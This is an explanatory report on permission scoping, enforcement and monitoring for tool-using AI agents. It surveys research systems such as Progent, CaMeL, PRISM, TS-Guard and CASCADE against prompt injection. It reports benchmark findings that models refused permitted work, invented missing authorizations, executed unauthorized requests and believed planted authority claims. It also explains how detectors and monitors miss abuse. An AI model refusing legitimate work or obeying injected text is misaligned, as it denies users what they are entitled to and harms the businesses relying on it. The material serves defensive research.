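1. A model reads the user's request and the tool list, then writes a policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as allowing refunds only on order 1042.
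2. When the agent makes a call, code compares it with the rules. The code blocks any call that a rule forbids or that no rule allows, and the agent receives an error message so that it can try something else.
3. After a call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call, which could contain malicious text. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
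4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, compares the policies. If *A* is the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A′* is the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically when *A′* ⊆ *A*. Any change that adds a permission needs approval.

In the shop, the policy might first allow a refund of any amount on order 1042. Once the lookup returns a price of $40, Progent can cap the refund at $40 without human approval. If a note in the order record leads the model to propose allowing refunds on order 1043 too, a person has to approve the change.

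Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attack tools that closely resembled the legitimate ones.

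*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assessed an earlier version of Progent and warned that malicious tool results could lead it to relax its own policy. The current version addresses this with an approval step for policy expansions, but the 1.0% result doesn't depend on that step, because the researchers set the system to approve every expansion automatically. With updates switched off, the initial policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

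Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the reviewer had fairly little work. The extra model calls take time, although the check on each tool call is ordinary code.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks on their own. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The absolute gain is smaller here, but the rules still apply if someone finds an attack that the model's training didn't cover.

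Progent assumes the user is honest, which is its main weakness for the returns shop. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, where the danger comes from strangers' emails. But the returns assistant's user is a customer, and a policy based on her request for $60 might allow a $60 refund. The shop would have to add what Progent calls a generic policy, a fixed set of rules that takes priority over anything the model writes.

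### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Many agents work with services such as Gmail, where the provider has already divided permissions into OAuth scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which of these scopes an agent needs. The agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then finds the set of scopes that covers the plan and permits the fewest operations, summed across the scopes.

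MiniScope sets *x*ᵥ to 1 for each scope *v* that it selects and to 0 for the others. It minimises the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ, provided that the selected scopes cover every planned call. Suppose the returns assistant has to read an order and email the customer. A scope for reading orders permits 6 operations, one for sending email permits 2, and full access permits 50. The total of cost(*v*) is 8 for the first two scopes and 50 for full access, so MiniScope selects the first two.

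If the agent lacks the scopes it needs, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. In one example, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent changes its plan and needs permission to delete messages, so the user sees a request for full access and can refuse, but refusing also stops the reply the user wanted.

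The researchers tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using model-generated requests. They report that it increased task time by 1–6%. For tasks spanning several applications, the average rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the same tasks took 20.50 seconds. The commercial models chose the smallest set of scopes only 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%.

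In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required users to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Real users might start approving everything out of habit, but the simulation can't show this because its user types are fixed.

Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used to reach outside services in 2025, and found six with more access than their functions required. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although OpenAI described the connector as read-only. The companies may have changed these settings since.

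MiniScope isn't designed to stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has already granted. If the assistant has a scope for issuing refunds, MiniScope will let it refund the wrong order. The researchers also didn't measure an attack success rate. To stop attacks within a granted OAuth scope, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which permits only the specific operations that the user's task implies, such as a $40 refund on order 1042. In tests on AgentDojo and a separate agent deployment, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who know about the defence may do better.

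### AgenTRIM and CaMeL

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and Giloni, 2026) shows an agent only the tools it needs for the current step and checks each call. The returns assistant would see the order lookup first and the refund tool only once the order qualified. Before deployment, AgenTRIM works out what the tools do from their code and records of past runs, so it doesn't have to rely on their descriptions.

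The AgenTRIM paper reports that the system substantially reduced attack success on AgentDojo while keeping task performance high, and that it also withstood attacks through tool descriptions. AgenTRIM may be harder to use with outside suppliers' tools, because the company often can't see their code.

CaMeL, the design that separates a planning model from a model that reads untrusted text, also tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

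1. The planning model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the other model extracts it. That model can't give instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
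5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

The labels matter because an attacker can do damage without changing the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a sales report to the address in a supplier's email. The plan is correct, but a stranger may have written the email. With labels, a policy can block a private report from being sent to an address that came from an unverified source. Only limiting the agent's tools would not help, because the task requires the email tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise notes that a sandbox, which restricts what software can reach, does not stop a misled agent from leaking data in a plausible message if the sandbox permits email.

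CaMeL is harder to adopt than Progent. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes inside the agent, and the agent completes fewer tasks with it, whereas a developer can insert Progent between an existing agent and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python's flexible rules make it hard to prove in advance that a plan is safe. CaMeL also shares Progent's weakness when the user is a customer.

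### PRISM and a rerun of the earlier designs

An agent may often use a tool it doesn't need, so in *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure a tool's necessity by removing it. They run a task in a test environment, reset the environment, and run the task again without the tool. The tool's necessity is the probability of success with it minus the probability without it.

In one case, an assistant had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used a command terminal in 31% of runs, so its past behaviour suggested it needed one. But without the terminal, it still finished the task by reading copies of the logs with another tool. Removing that other tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

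PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a short list of tools. To choose the lists, it considers how far an attacker could get by using the output of one tool as the input to another. The researchers measure this with the "blast radius", the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the most useful starting point. They compared PRISM with earlier designs on 325 tasks from three benchmarks, using four older models:

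| Design | Tasks completed | Tools available, on average | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

With PRISM, the task completion rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Results were worse on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools, where agents completed 71.3% of tasks and the blast radius was 23.6%. In 6.8% of sessions, PRISM couldn't clearly identify which role applied and prompted the user to approve the extra tools.

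The blast radius is the number of tools an agent can reach, so it doesn't measure how much money could be lost. In the returns shop, the refund tool could account for nearly all the possible loss, and the assistant has to keep it. Cutting the number of reachable tools by 84% could therefore leave the shop's largest possible loss unchanged.

Luo and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's 486 injection cases and counted how often the agent carried out at least one high-risk action. The rate was 58.2% with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Progent did much worse here than in its own paper, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded.

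The studies measured different outcomes, which explains some of the gap, since an agent can take a high-risk action without achieving the attacker's goal. The policies also differed. Shi and colleagues had a model write a policy for each task, while Luo and colleagues wrote one template for each type of task. A company that relies on general templates would probably see results closer to those of Luo and colleagues, though they were promoting a competing design.

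All these tests use simulated environments, which return a narrower range of data than real systems do. PRISM also relies on future tasks resembling those it has tested. If the returns shop started selling furniture, the assistant might need tools that PRISM had removed.

### Telling a model its limits, or enforcing them

A company could skip this machinery and tell the model what each user may do. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a consulting firm. The scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one fact, such as the user's permissions or whether the system has verified a document's author. The agent should carry out the request in one scenario and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right,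 so one that always refuses scores zero.

| What the agent had | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Verified sources and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same information, plus code that blocks unauthorized calls | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Telling the models their limits helped a lot, but they still carried out about one unauthorized request in seven. Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of the unauthorized requests. Some models also treated false statements about authority as true when the researchers placed those statements in a document. This happened in 25 of 300 runs.

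The researchers calculated the last row from the earlier results, because code that blocks every unauthorized call removes these failures by definition. The row is therefore an upper limit on what a real check could achieve. For two-thirds of the pairs, code could look up the user's permissions in a list. For the others, it would have to determine whose text led to the call, which requires tracking data as CaMeL does.

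Enforcement doesn't ensure that an agent completes authorized requests. Even with full information, the models failed to complete 37% of them. In a review of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals to use sensitive material, such as personnel records, that the user had permission to use. In another 12%, the model responded that the user lacked an authorization, although the system had not reported this. Some failures occurred because the test stopped after five turns. Excluding those, the models completed 66.7% of authorized requests, and newer models may do better.

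At the returns shop, these failures would keep honest customers from getting their money. The shop can enforce the cap in code and let staff handle claims that the assistant wrongly refuses. The code should run on the shop's server, because a logged-in user can bypass checks that run on the user's side (*Why Trust Your Agent?*, 2026).

### When there is no smallest permission

Least privilege assumes that a task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their APIs. One set is smaller than another only if the larger set permits everything the smaller one does, and more. Two sets can each be enough for a task, with no smaller set that would work, but neither is smaller than the other if each permits operations that the other doesn't.

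This was true of 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business services, depending on the type of login, and of 3.2% of tasks on Google's APIs. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates may differ for the tasks that companies give their agents.

One Google task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough:

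| Permission | Operations it allows | Operations that change something | Services it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery access | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google's cloud | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about leaks might prefer BigQuery access because it reaches fewer services, while one worried about damage might prefer the read-only permission. MiniScope would choose the one with fewer operations because it compares permissions by that number, but the number doesn't determine which risk matters more to the company.

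Permissions that allow the same task can differ greatly in how much else they allow. On Microsoft Graph, one task can be done with either a permission that reaches 355 parts of the API or one that reaches 11. Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating, so an administrator who looks only at the rating wouldn't see the difference.

Xu also asked six leading models to pick from lists that mixed minimal sets with larger ones. The models picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent chose a minimal set would count nearly all of those choices as perfect.

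Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. Providers could also add intermediate permissions to fill some of the gaps. The returns shop runs its own order system, so it can create a permission to refund one order instead of choosing from another company's list.

### Permissions that combine

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose the shop adds an agent that reads warehouse reports and marks returned goods as damaged, but can't pay anyone. The returns assistant can pay refunds but can't mark goods as damaged, and it relies on the mark when deciding whether to pay. Someone who misleads the warehouse agent can now get a refund, although each agent has only the permissions it needs.

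*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps only the arrows where the agents' combined permissions span distant or sensitive parts of the company. The company can then follow the arrows to see what each agent could bring about through others.

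Parisel measures distance by arranging the company's resources in a tree. If the closest branch that two resources share is *D* levels below the top, the distance between them is 2^−(2*D* + 1). Two resources that share only the top level, the whole company, are 0.5 apart, while two in the same department, one level down, are 0.125 apart. The method multiplies this distance by up to 2 for sensitive resources. The company chooses the threshold above which an arrow counts.

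Parisel has not tested this theory on deployed agents. An arrow shows only that one agent could influence another, and a low threshold would produce many warnings about harmless links. But the method would draw attention to the link between the warehouse agent and the returns assistant, which a review of each agent's permissions could miss.

A company could then forbid the combination. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes permissions with three parts: a maximum for each role, a classifier that identifies what the current task needs, and a list of combinations that company policy prohibits. In the shop, such a list could stop text from the warehouse agent from triggering a payment unless a staff member had confirmed the damage.

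Repeated use of one permission can cause the same problem, as with the two $25 refunds on a $40 kettle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on such accumulated effects as one of the main gaps in existing systems. A running total of refunds solves the problem for one order, but someone has to work out in advance which quantity to add up.

### Misuse within the task

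Some misuse requires no permissions beyond those the agent needs for legitimate work. Shi and colleagues say Progent is not meant to prevent such misuse. They left two travel attacks out of their tests because the attacks steered the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another, and the agent needed permission to book either. Most of PRISM's remaining failures on AgentDojo came from tasks that required the agent to change something.

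*Why Trust Your Agent?* reports a similar result from a medical application in which agents write diagnostic reports. Moving the work to a more restricted process reduced attack success for every model tested, but it made no difference when attackers manipulated a diagnosis through the patient data. An agent can't write a diagnosis without reading that data, so removing its access would also prevent legitimate diagnoses.

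The returns assistant has the same difficulty with a customer who falsely says that her kettle arrived cracked. The order is hers, she bought it last week, and she paid $40. The cap limits the loss to $40, but any permission that lets the assistant refund an honest customer also lets it refund her. If 50 customers tell the same lie, the shop loses $2,000, and every refund passes its checks.

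## Does monitoring catch misuse that the permissions allow?

Monitoring can catch patterns of misuse that the permissions allow. If 50 customers falsely report that their kettles arrived cracked, each $40 refund passes the returns shop's checks, but 50 such reports in one week might look odd to someone who sees them together. Monitoring is less dependable for single tool calls. Nearly all calls are legitimate, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

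### Recording, alerting, blocking and asking

Companies use "monitoring" for four measures that act at different times:

| Measure | When it acts | In the returns shop | What it must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | After the call, when someone investigates | Staff trace an odd refund back to a conversation | The customer, the agent, the call and the refund that resulted |
| Alert | During or after the call, which goes ahead | Staff get a message when cracked-kettle refunds double | The same, plus the rule that raised the alert and what staff concluded |
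| Block at a gateway | Before the call | The gateway rejects a refund on someone else's order | The customer, the agent, the proposed call, the rule that blocked it, and the fact that no money moved |
| Approval | Before the call, which waits | A manager decides on a late refund | The customer, the agent, what the manager saw and decided, the call that then ran, and the refund |

Only blocking and approval can prevent a loss. After an alert, the shop may be able to reverse a refund, but it can't get back data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

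The record of an approval should include what the approver saw. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved a message whose harmful part was off the screen, so a log showing only "approved" would have been misleading.

### Linking a refund to a conversation

The information about one refund is spread over several systems. The chat software has the customer's messages, the MCP server has the function name and arguments, and the order system has the payment. If these records share no identifier, staff have to match them by time, which is hard when the assistant serves hundreds of customers at once. A useful record would connect four things:

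| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Customer 881, with a verified login |
| Agent | Returns assistant, version 14, with its model and instructions |
| Tool call | Call 5520: refund tool, order 1042, $40 |
| Business result | Refund 3071: $40 paid, total refunded on the order now $40 |

Developers can easily leave the business result out of the logs because the tool has already returned a success message. That message may show only that the payment system accepted the request, and the payment could still fail or go out twice. If the assistant uses one account for all customers, the order system's log also records only the assistant's identity unless the shop passes on the customer's.

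Even this record doesn't show why the model made the call. To find out whether injected text caused it, investigators need everything the model had read, including the tool descriptions at the time. Keeping this takes storage and creates another collection of customers' messages that could leak.

### The NSA's findings on logs and approvals

The NSA found in May 2026 that the MCP specification gives only basic guidance on logging and leaves the rest to developers. Many implementations keep no logs or record only "minimal operational metadata". Some also have no way to build in approvals. Even where approvals exist, a server that the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without anyone approving the change.

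The agency recommends that organisations:

- log every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result
- make it possible to trace a sequence of actions across sessions
- detect repeated or malformed requests and failed authorizations
- send these records to the security monitoring they already have
- inspect each tool's output before passing it to another tool

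Alerts on malformed requests and failed authorizations would miss a customer who falsely claims her kettle is cracked to get a refund, because her claim causes neither. Logging the exact parameters and identities would help the shop more, because staff could count her refunds later.

The NSA also advises caution with security proxies built for MCP because it considers them limited and still maturing. Its expert guidance is based on known problems and demonstrations. It did not run trials to measure how much losses fall with better logs or approvals.

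### The Agent Control Standard

A company with several kinds of agent would like to monitor them all in the same way. Pillar Security, which sells such monitoring, points out that each vendor's controls cover only its own product, while an agent may start in a programmer's editor, call an MCP server and finish in an online business application.

The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, is an open format meant to solve this problem. Two people at the security company Zenity coordinate it, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. It works as follows:

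1. The agent's software pauses at a fixed point, called a hook, such as just before a tool call.
2. It sends the details to a separate program, the Guardian.
3. The Guardian applies the company's rules and returns a verdict.
4. The agent's software carries out the verdict and adds the step to a log.

The launch announcement lists the verdicts "allow", "deny" and "modify", and the Agent Control Standard's draft specification adds "ask" and "defer". If the assistant proposed a $60 refund on a $40 kettle, the Guardian could deny it or change the amount to $40.

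The log makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry has a hash, *hₙ* = SHA-256(*eₙ* ‖ *hₙ₋₁*), where ‖ joins the new entry, *eₙ*, to the previous hash, *hₙ₋₁*. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches. But in the basic version, an entry doesn't have to include a hash of the request's content, so someone might change a stored refund amount without causing a mismatch. An optional audit profile closes this gap. Another optional profile records where each piece of data came from, which would help staff trace a refund to injected text.

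So far, the published evidence for the standard consists mainly of software tests. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) contributes code that connects three agent products to a Guardian, with 40 automated tests, all of which passed. Rock Lambros, one of the standard's coordinators, reviewed the code and found that its messages didn't follow the standard's own format. The tests had passed because the example Guardian contained the same mistake, and Lambros wrote that "green tests on a security control are worse than no tests". Two of the three connections also let a call proceed if the Guardian returned an unrecognised verdict.

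bar-capsule then corrected the format and added tests against the official specification. The earlier code blocked a call by default if the Guardian didn't answer, but the revised code follows the standard's default, which is to let the call proceed and log the fact. A company can choose to block the call instead, which would suit a refund tool, because a customer can wait for a refund while someone restarts the Guardian.

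Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, with the same initials, that blocks an action if the check fails. It gives an example of why a check needs context. An agent can safely use its access to Slack, a workplace messaging service, to post a meeting summary, but the same access becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An ordinary permission check can't distinguish the two cases, but a check that takes into account what the agent has read can. Microsoft's check uses only the information that the agent's software passes to it, so the shop would have to include the total already refunded.

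The software tests show that a Guardian can stop a call, but how many abusive calls it would recognise depends on the rules a company gives it. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) also points out that people often authorise an agent's goal without authorising each action. If a manager tells the assistant to "sort out the complaints about the faulty batch", she may or may not have meant to allow late refunds. A reviewer can't tell from a log of tool calls if nobody recorded her decision.

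### Having a second model judge each call

When nobody can write a suitable rule in code, a company can have a second model read the conversation and judge each tool call before it runs. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, a small model trained to do this. It assesses whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack in the text the agent has read, and whether the call is safe.

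One of their tests used logs from AgentDojo, with 868 steps labelled safe and 352 labelled unsafe. The false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and detection rates in the paper:

| Detector | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 1.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o caught everything partly because it also flagged most of the safe steps. Qwen3Guard screens text for harmful content, but a misdirected tool call often contains nothing that looks harmful.

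Mou and colleagues also compared two ways of responding to a warning. The agent can stop, or it can receive TS-Guard's explanation and try to finish the task safely. With GPT-4o as the agent in AgentDojo, the results were:

| Response to a warning | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the agent | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and let it continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

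Compared with stopping the agent, explaining the warning to it preserved nearly all of the protection and let it complete about twice as many tasks. With another model, Qwen2.5-14B, explanations reduced attacks from 17.6% to 1.8% but left task completion almost unchanged. On another benchmark, 7.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent received the full explanation, compared with 26.0% when it received only a safety rating.

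*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested TS-Guard again and found it 91.7% accurate on the AgentDojo steps but only 56.6% accurate on ATBench, which has detectors judge whole runs. ATBench was harder for TS-Guard because its developers trained it to judge single steps. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a good score on one test will carry over to another.

The paper's own detector, StepGuard, scored 95.7% and 71.2% on the same two tests. Its training data included matched conversations that are identical up to one step, then continue with either a safe or an unsafe action. The data also included harmless uses of the same tools, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. When StepGuard checked an agent's calls in two benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell by 77.3%, while task completion fell by 2.8 percentage points. Results on fixed sets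 of attacks may not hold against attackers who adapt to the detector.

These detectors look for harmful requests and injected instructions, and the lying customer's conversation contains neither. It contains a polite complaint, an order lookup and a refund for the right amount, just as an honest customer's would.

### When abuse is rare

In the AgentDojo logs, 29% of the steps were unsafe. Zheng and colleagues note that unsafe actions are rare in real use, and this greatly changes what an alert means. Suppose a shop's agents make 100,000 calls, of which 10 are abusive. A detector catches 90% of abusive calls and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

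| | Abusive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Alerts | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |

Only about one alert in 112 flags real abuse. If staff spend five minutes on each alert, they will work for 84 hours to find nine abusive calls. At $40 per call, finding them recovers at most $360.

More generally, the share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of calls that are abusive. In this example, raising *d* from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert. *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be real.

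In the AgentDojo test, 83% of TS-Guard's alerts were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would raise about 9 true alerts and 7,400 false ones on the shop's 100,000 calls.

The shop can get a higher share of true alerts by checking only refunds. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 calls are refunds, and they include all 10 abusive calls. The 1% detector would then raise 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, which staff can review in five hours. It would miss any abuse of the order-lookup tool, such as an attempt to read other customers' records, so the order system still has to check who owns each order.

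### One detector with two false-alarm rates

A company comparing detectors also needs to know how their developers counted results. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined the decision their own detector, CASCADE, made on each of 5,000 test texts. CASCADE applies a set of rules to each text, compares it with known examples, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

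The score depends on whether a referral counts as an alarm. Both rows below describe the same run:

| What counts as an alarm | Malicious texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and referrals | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| Blocks only | 0.8% | 1.5% |

CASCADE's 94.8% detection rate and 1.5% false-alarm rate are misleading when combined, because it sent 68.5% of the test texts to a person for review. That share would be lower in ordinary traffic, since about 70% of the test texts were malicious. But CASCADE also referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or about 10%. At that rate, staff would have to review about 10,000 of every 100,000 honest calls.

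The test data also made CASCADE look better. About two-thirds of the records consisted of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and one only around harmless texts, so a detector could classify these records by the wrapper alone. A simple rule that did this caught 72.8% of all malicious texts with no false alarms, while a separate rule engine with 93 patterns caught only 61.1%.

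Because many texts appeared both with and without a wrapper, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure the effect directly:

| | Without wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious texts flagged | 86.0% | 98.0% |

After its developers removed the wrapped texts and duplicates, CASCADE caught 85.8% of malicious texts and flagged 21.1% of harmless ones. Those rates are probably closer to what a company would see, although the developers tested CASCADE on data they had also used to build it.

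The audit also found that CASCADE's software didn't work as described. It was supposed to block any text whose risk score passed a threshold, but this rule blocked nothing after the first 48 texts. The software ran a check intended for tool outputs on the beginning of each input. That check caused all 23 cases in which CASCADE blocked a harmless text, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

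Adding a local language model to review some of the uncertain cases cut referrals from 68.5% to 38.6% of the texts, but raised the share of harmless texts that CASCADE blocked from 1.5% to 4.7%. Each review took about 2.5 seconds, a delay that a customer waiting for a refund might not notice but that would matter at a busy gateway.

They also checked the papers on six other MCP defences and found usable false-alarm rates in only three:

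- MCPShield denied between 2.4% and 29.4% of calls to harmless servers, depending on the model it used.
- MINDGUARD had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% at a strict setting that caught 91.2% of attacks, but 38.9% at a permissive one.
- A defence that combines signed tool descriptions with checks by a model had a rate of 21.6%, and it reduced task completion from 93.5% to 78.4%.

MCP Guardian places a login check, rate limits, pattern matching and logging between agents and tools, and adds only 3–4 milliseconds per call. Its paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the delay is the only drawback a buyer can judge. The tests used different data, so buyers can't use these figures to rank the products.

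The shop could measure false alarms itself by running a detector for a few weeks and logging its results without blocking any calls. Measuring missed abuse is harder. Staff could review a random sample of calls that the detector didn't flag, but if one in 10,000 of those calls is abusive, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### Do approval requests wear people out?

A person who approves tool calls faces the same low rate of abuse. After seeing several hundred legitimate requests, they have good reason to expect the next one to be legitimate too, and may stop reading carefully.

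A coding-agent vendor found a high approval rate among its users, which is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't establish it. Researchers could measure fatigue by mixing requests they know to be harmful into the queue, then comparing the share that reviewers catch at the start of a shift with the share they catch at the end.

A shop can send its manager fewer requests by having code handle the clear cases. Code can pay a $40 refund on day 10 and reject a $60 refund on a $40 kettle, so the manager sees only cases that need judgement, such as a customer who was in hospital when the 30-day refund period ended.

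A person approving a refund can't check a message that reads only "Refund $40?" The request should show the purchase date, the price, any earlier refunds and the customer's own words. The order system should supply the figures so that a misled model can't change them.

### Patterns across many calls

A company can detect some abuse only by looking at many calls together. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that a system which evaluates each request in isolation can't enforce rules that depend on what happened before, so the protocol it proposes combines a fixed risk score for each request with a record of earlier ones. The shop's running total of refunds applies the same idea to a single order.

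The 50 lying customers have 50 different orders, so the shop needs to count refunds across orders. If it normally pays five refunds a week for cracked kettles, it could alert staff when the weekly total passes 15. Ordinary code can count these refunds, provided the log records a reason for each one. Staff would get at most one alert a week instead of a thousand.

The alert wouldn't show whether the customers were lying or the factory had shipped a bad batch. Staff could ask for photographs, inspect returned kettles, or check whether the accounts share a card or an address. But if the same 50 false claims were spread over a year, the weekly count would rise only from five to about six, and the alert would never go off.
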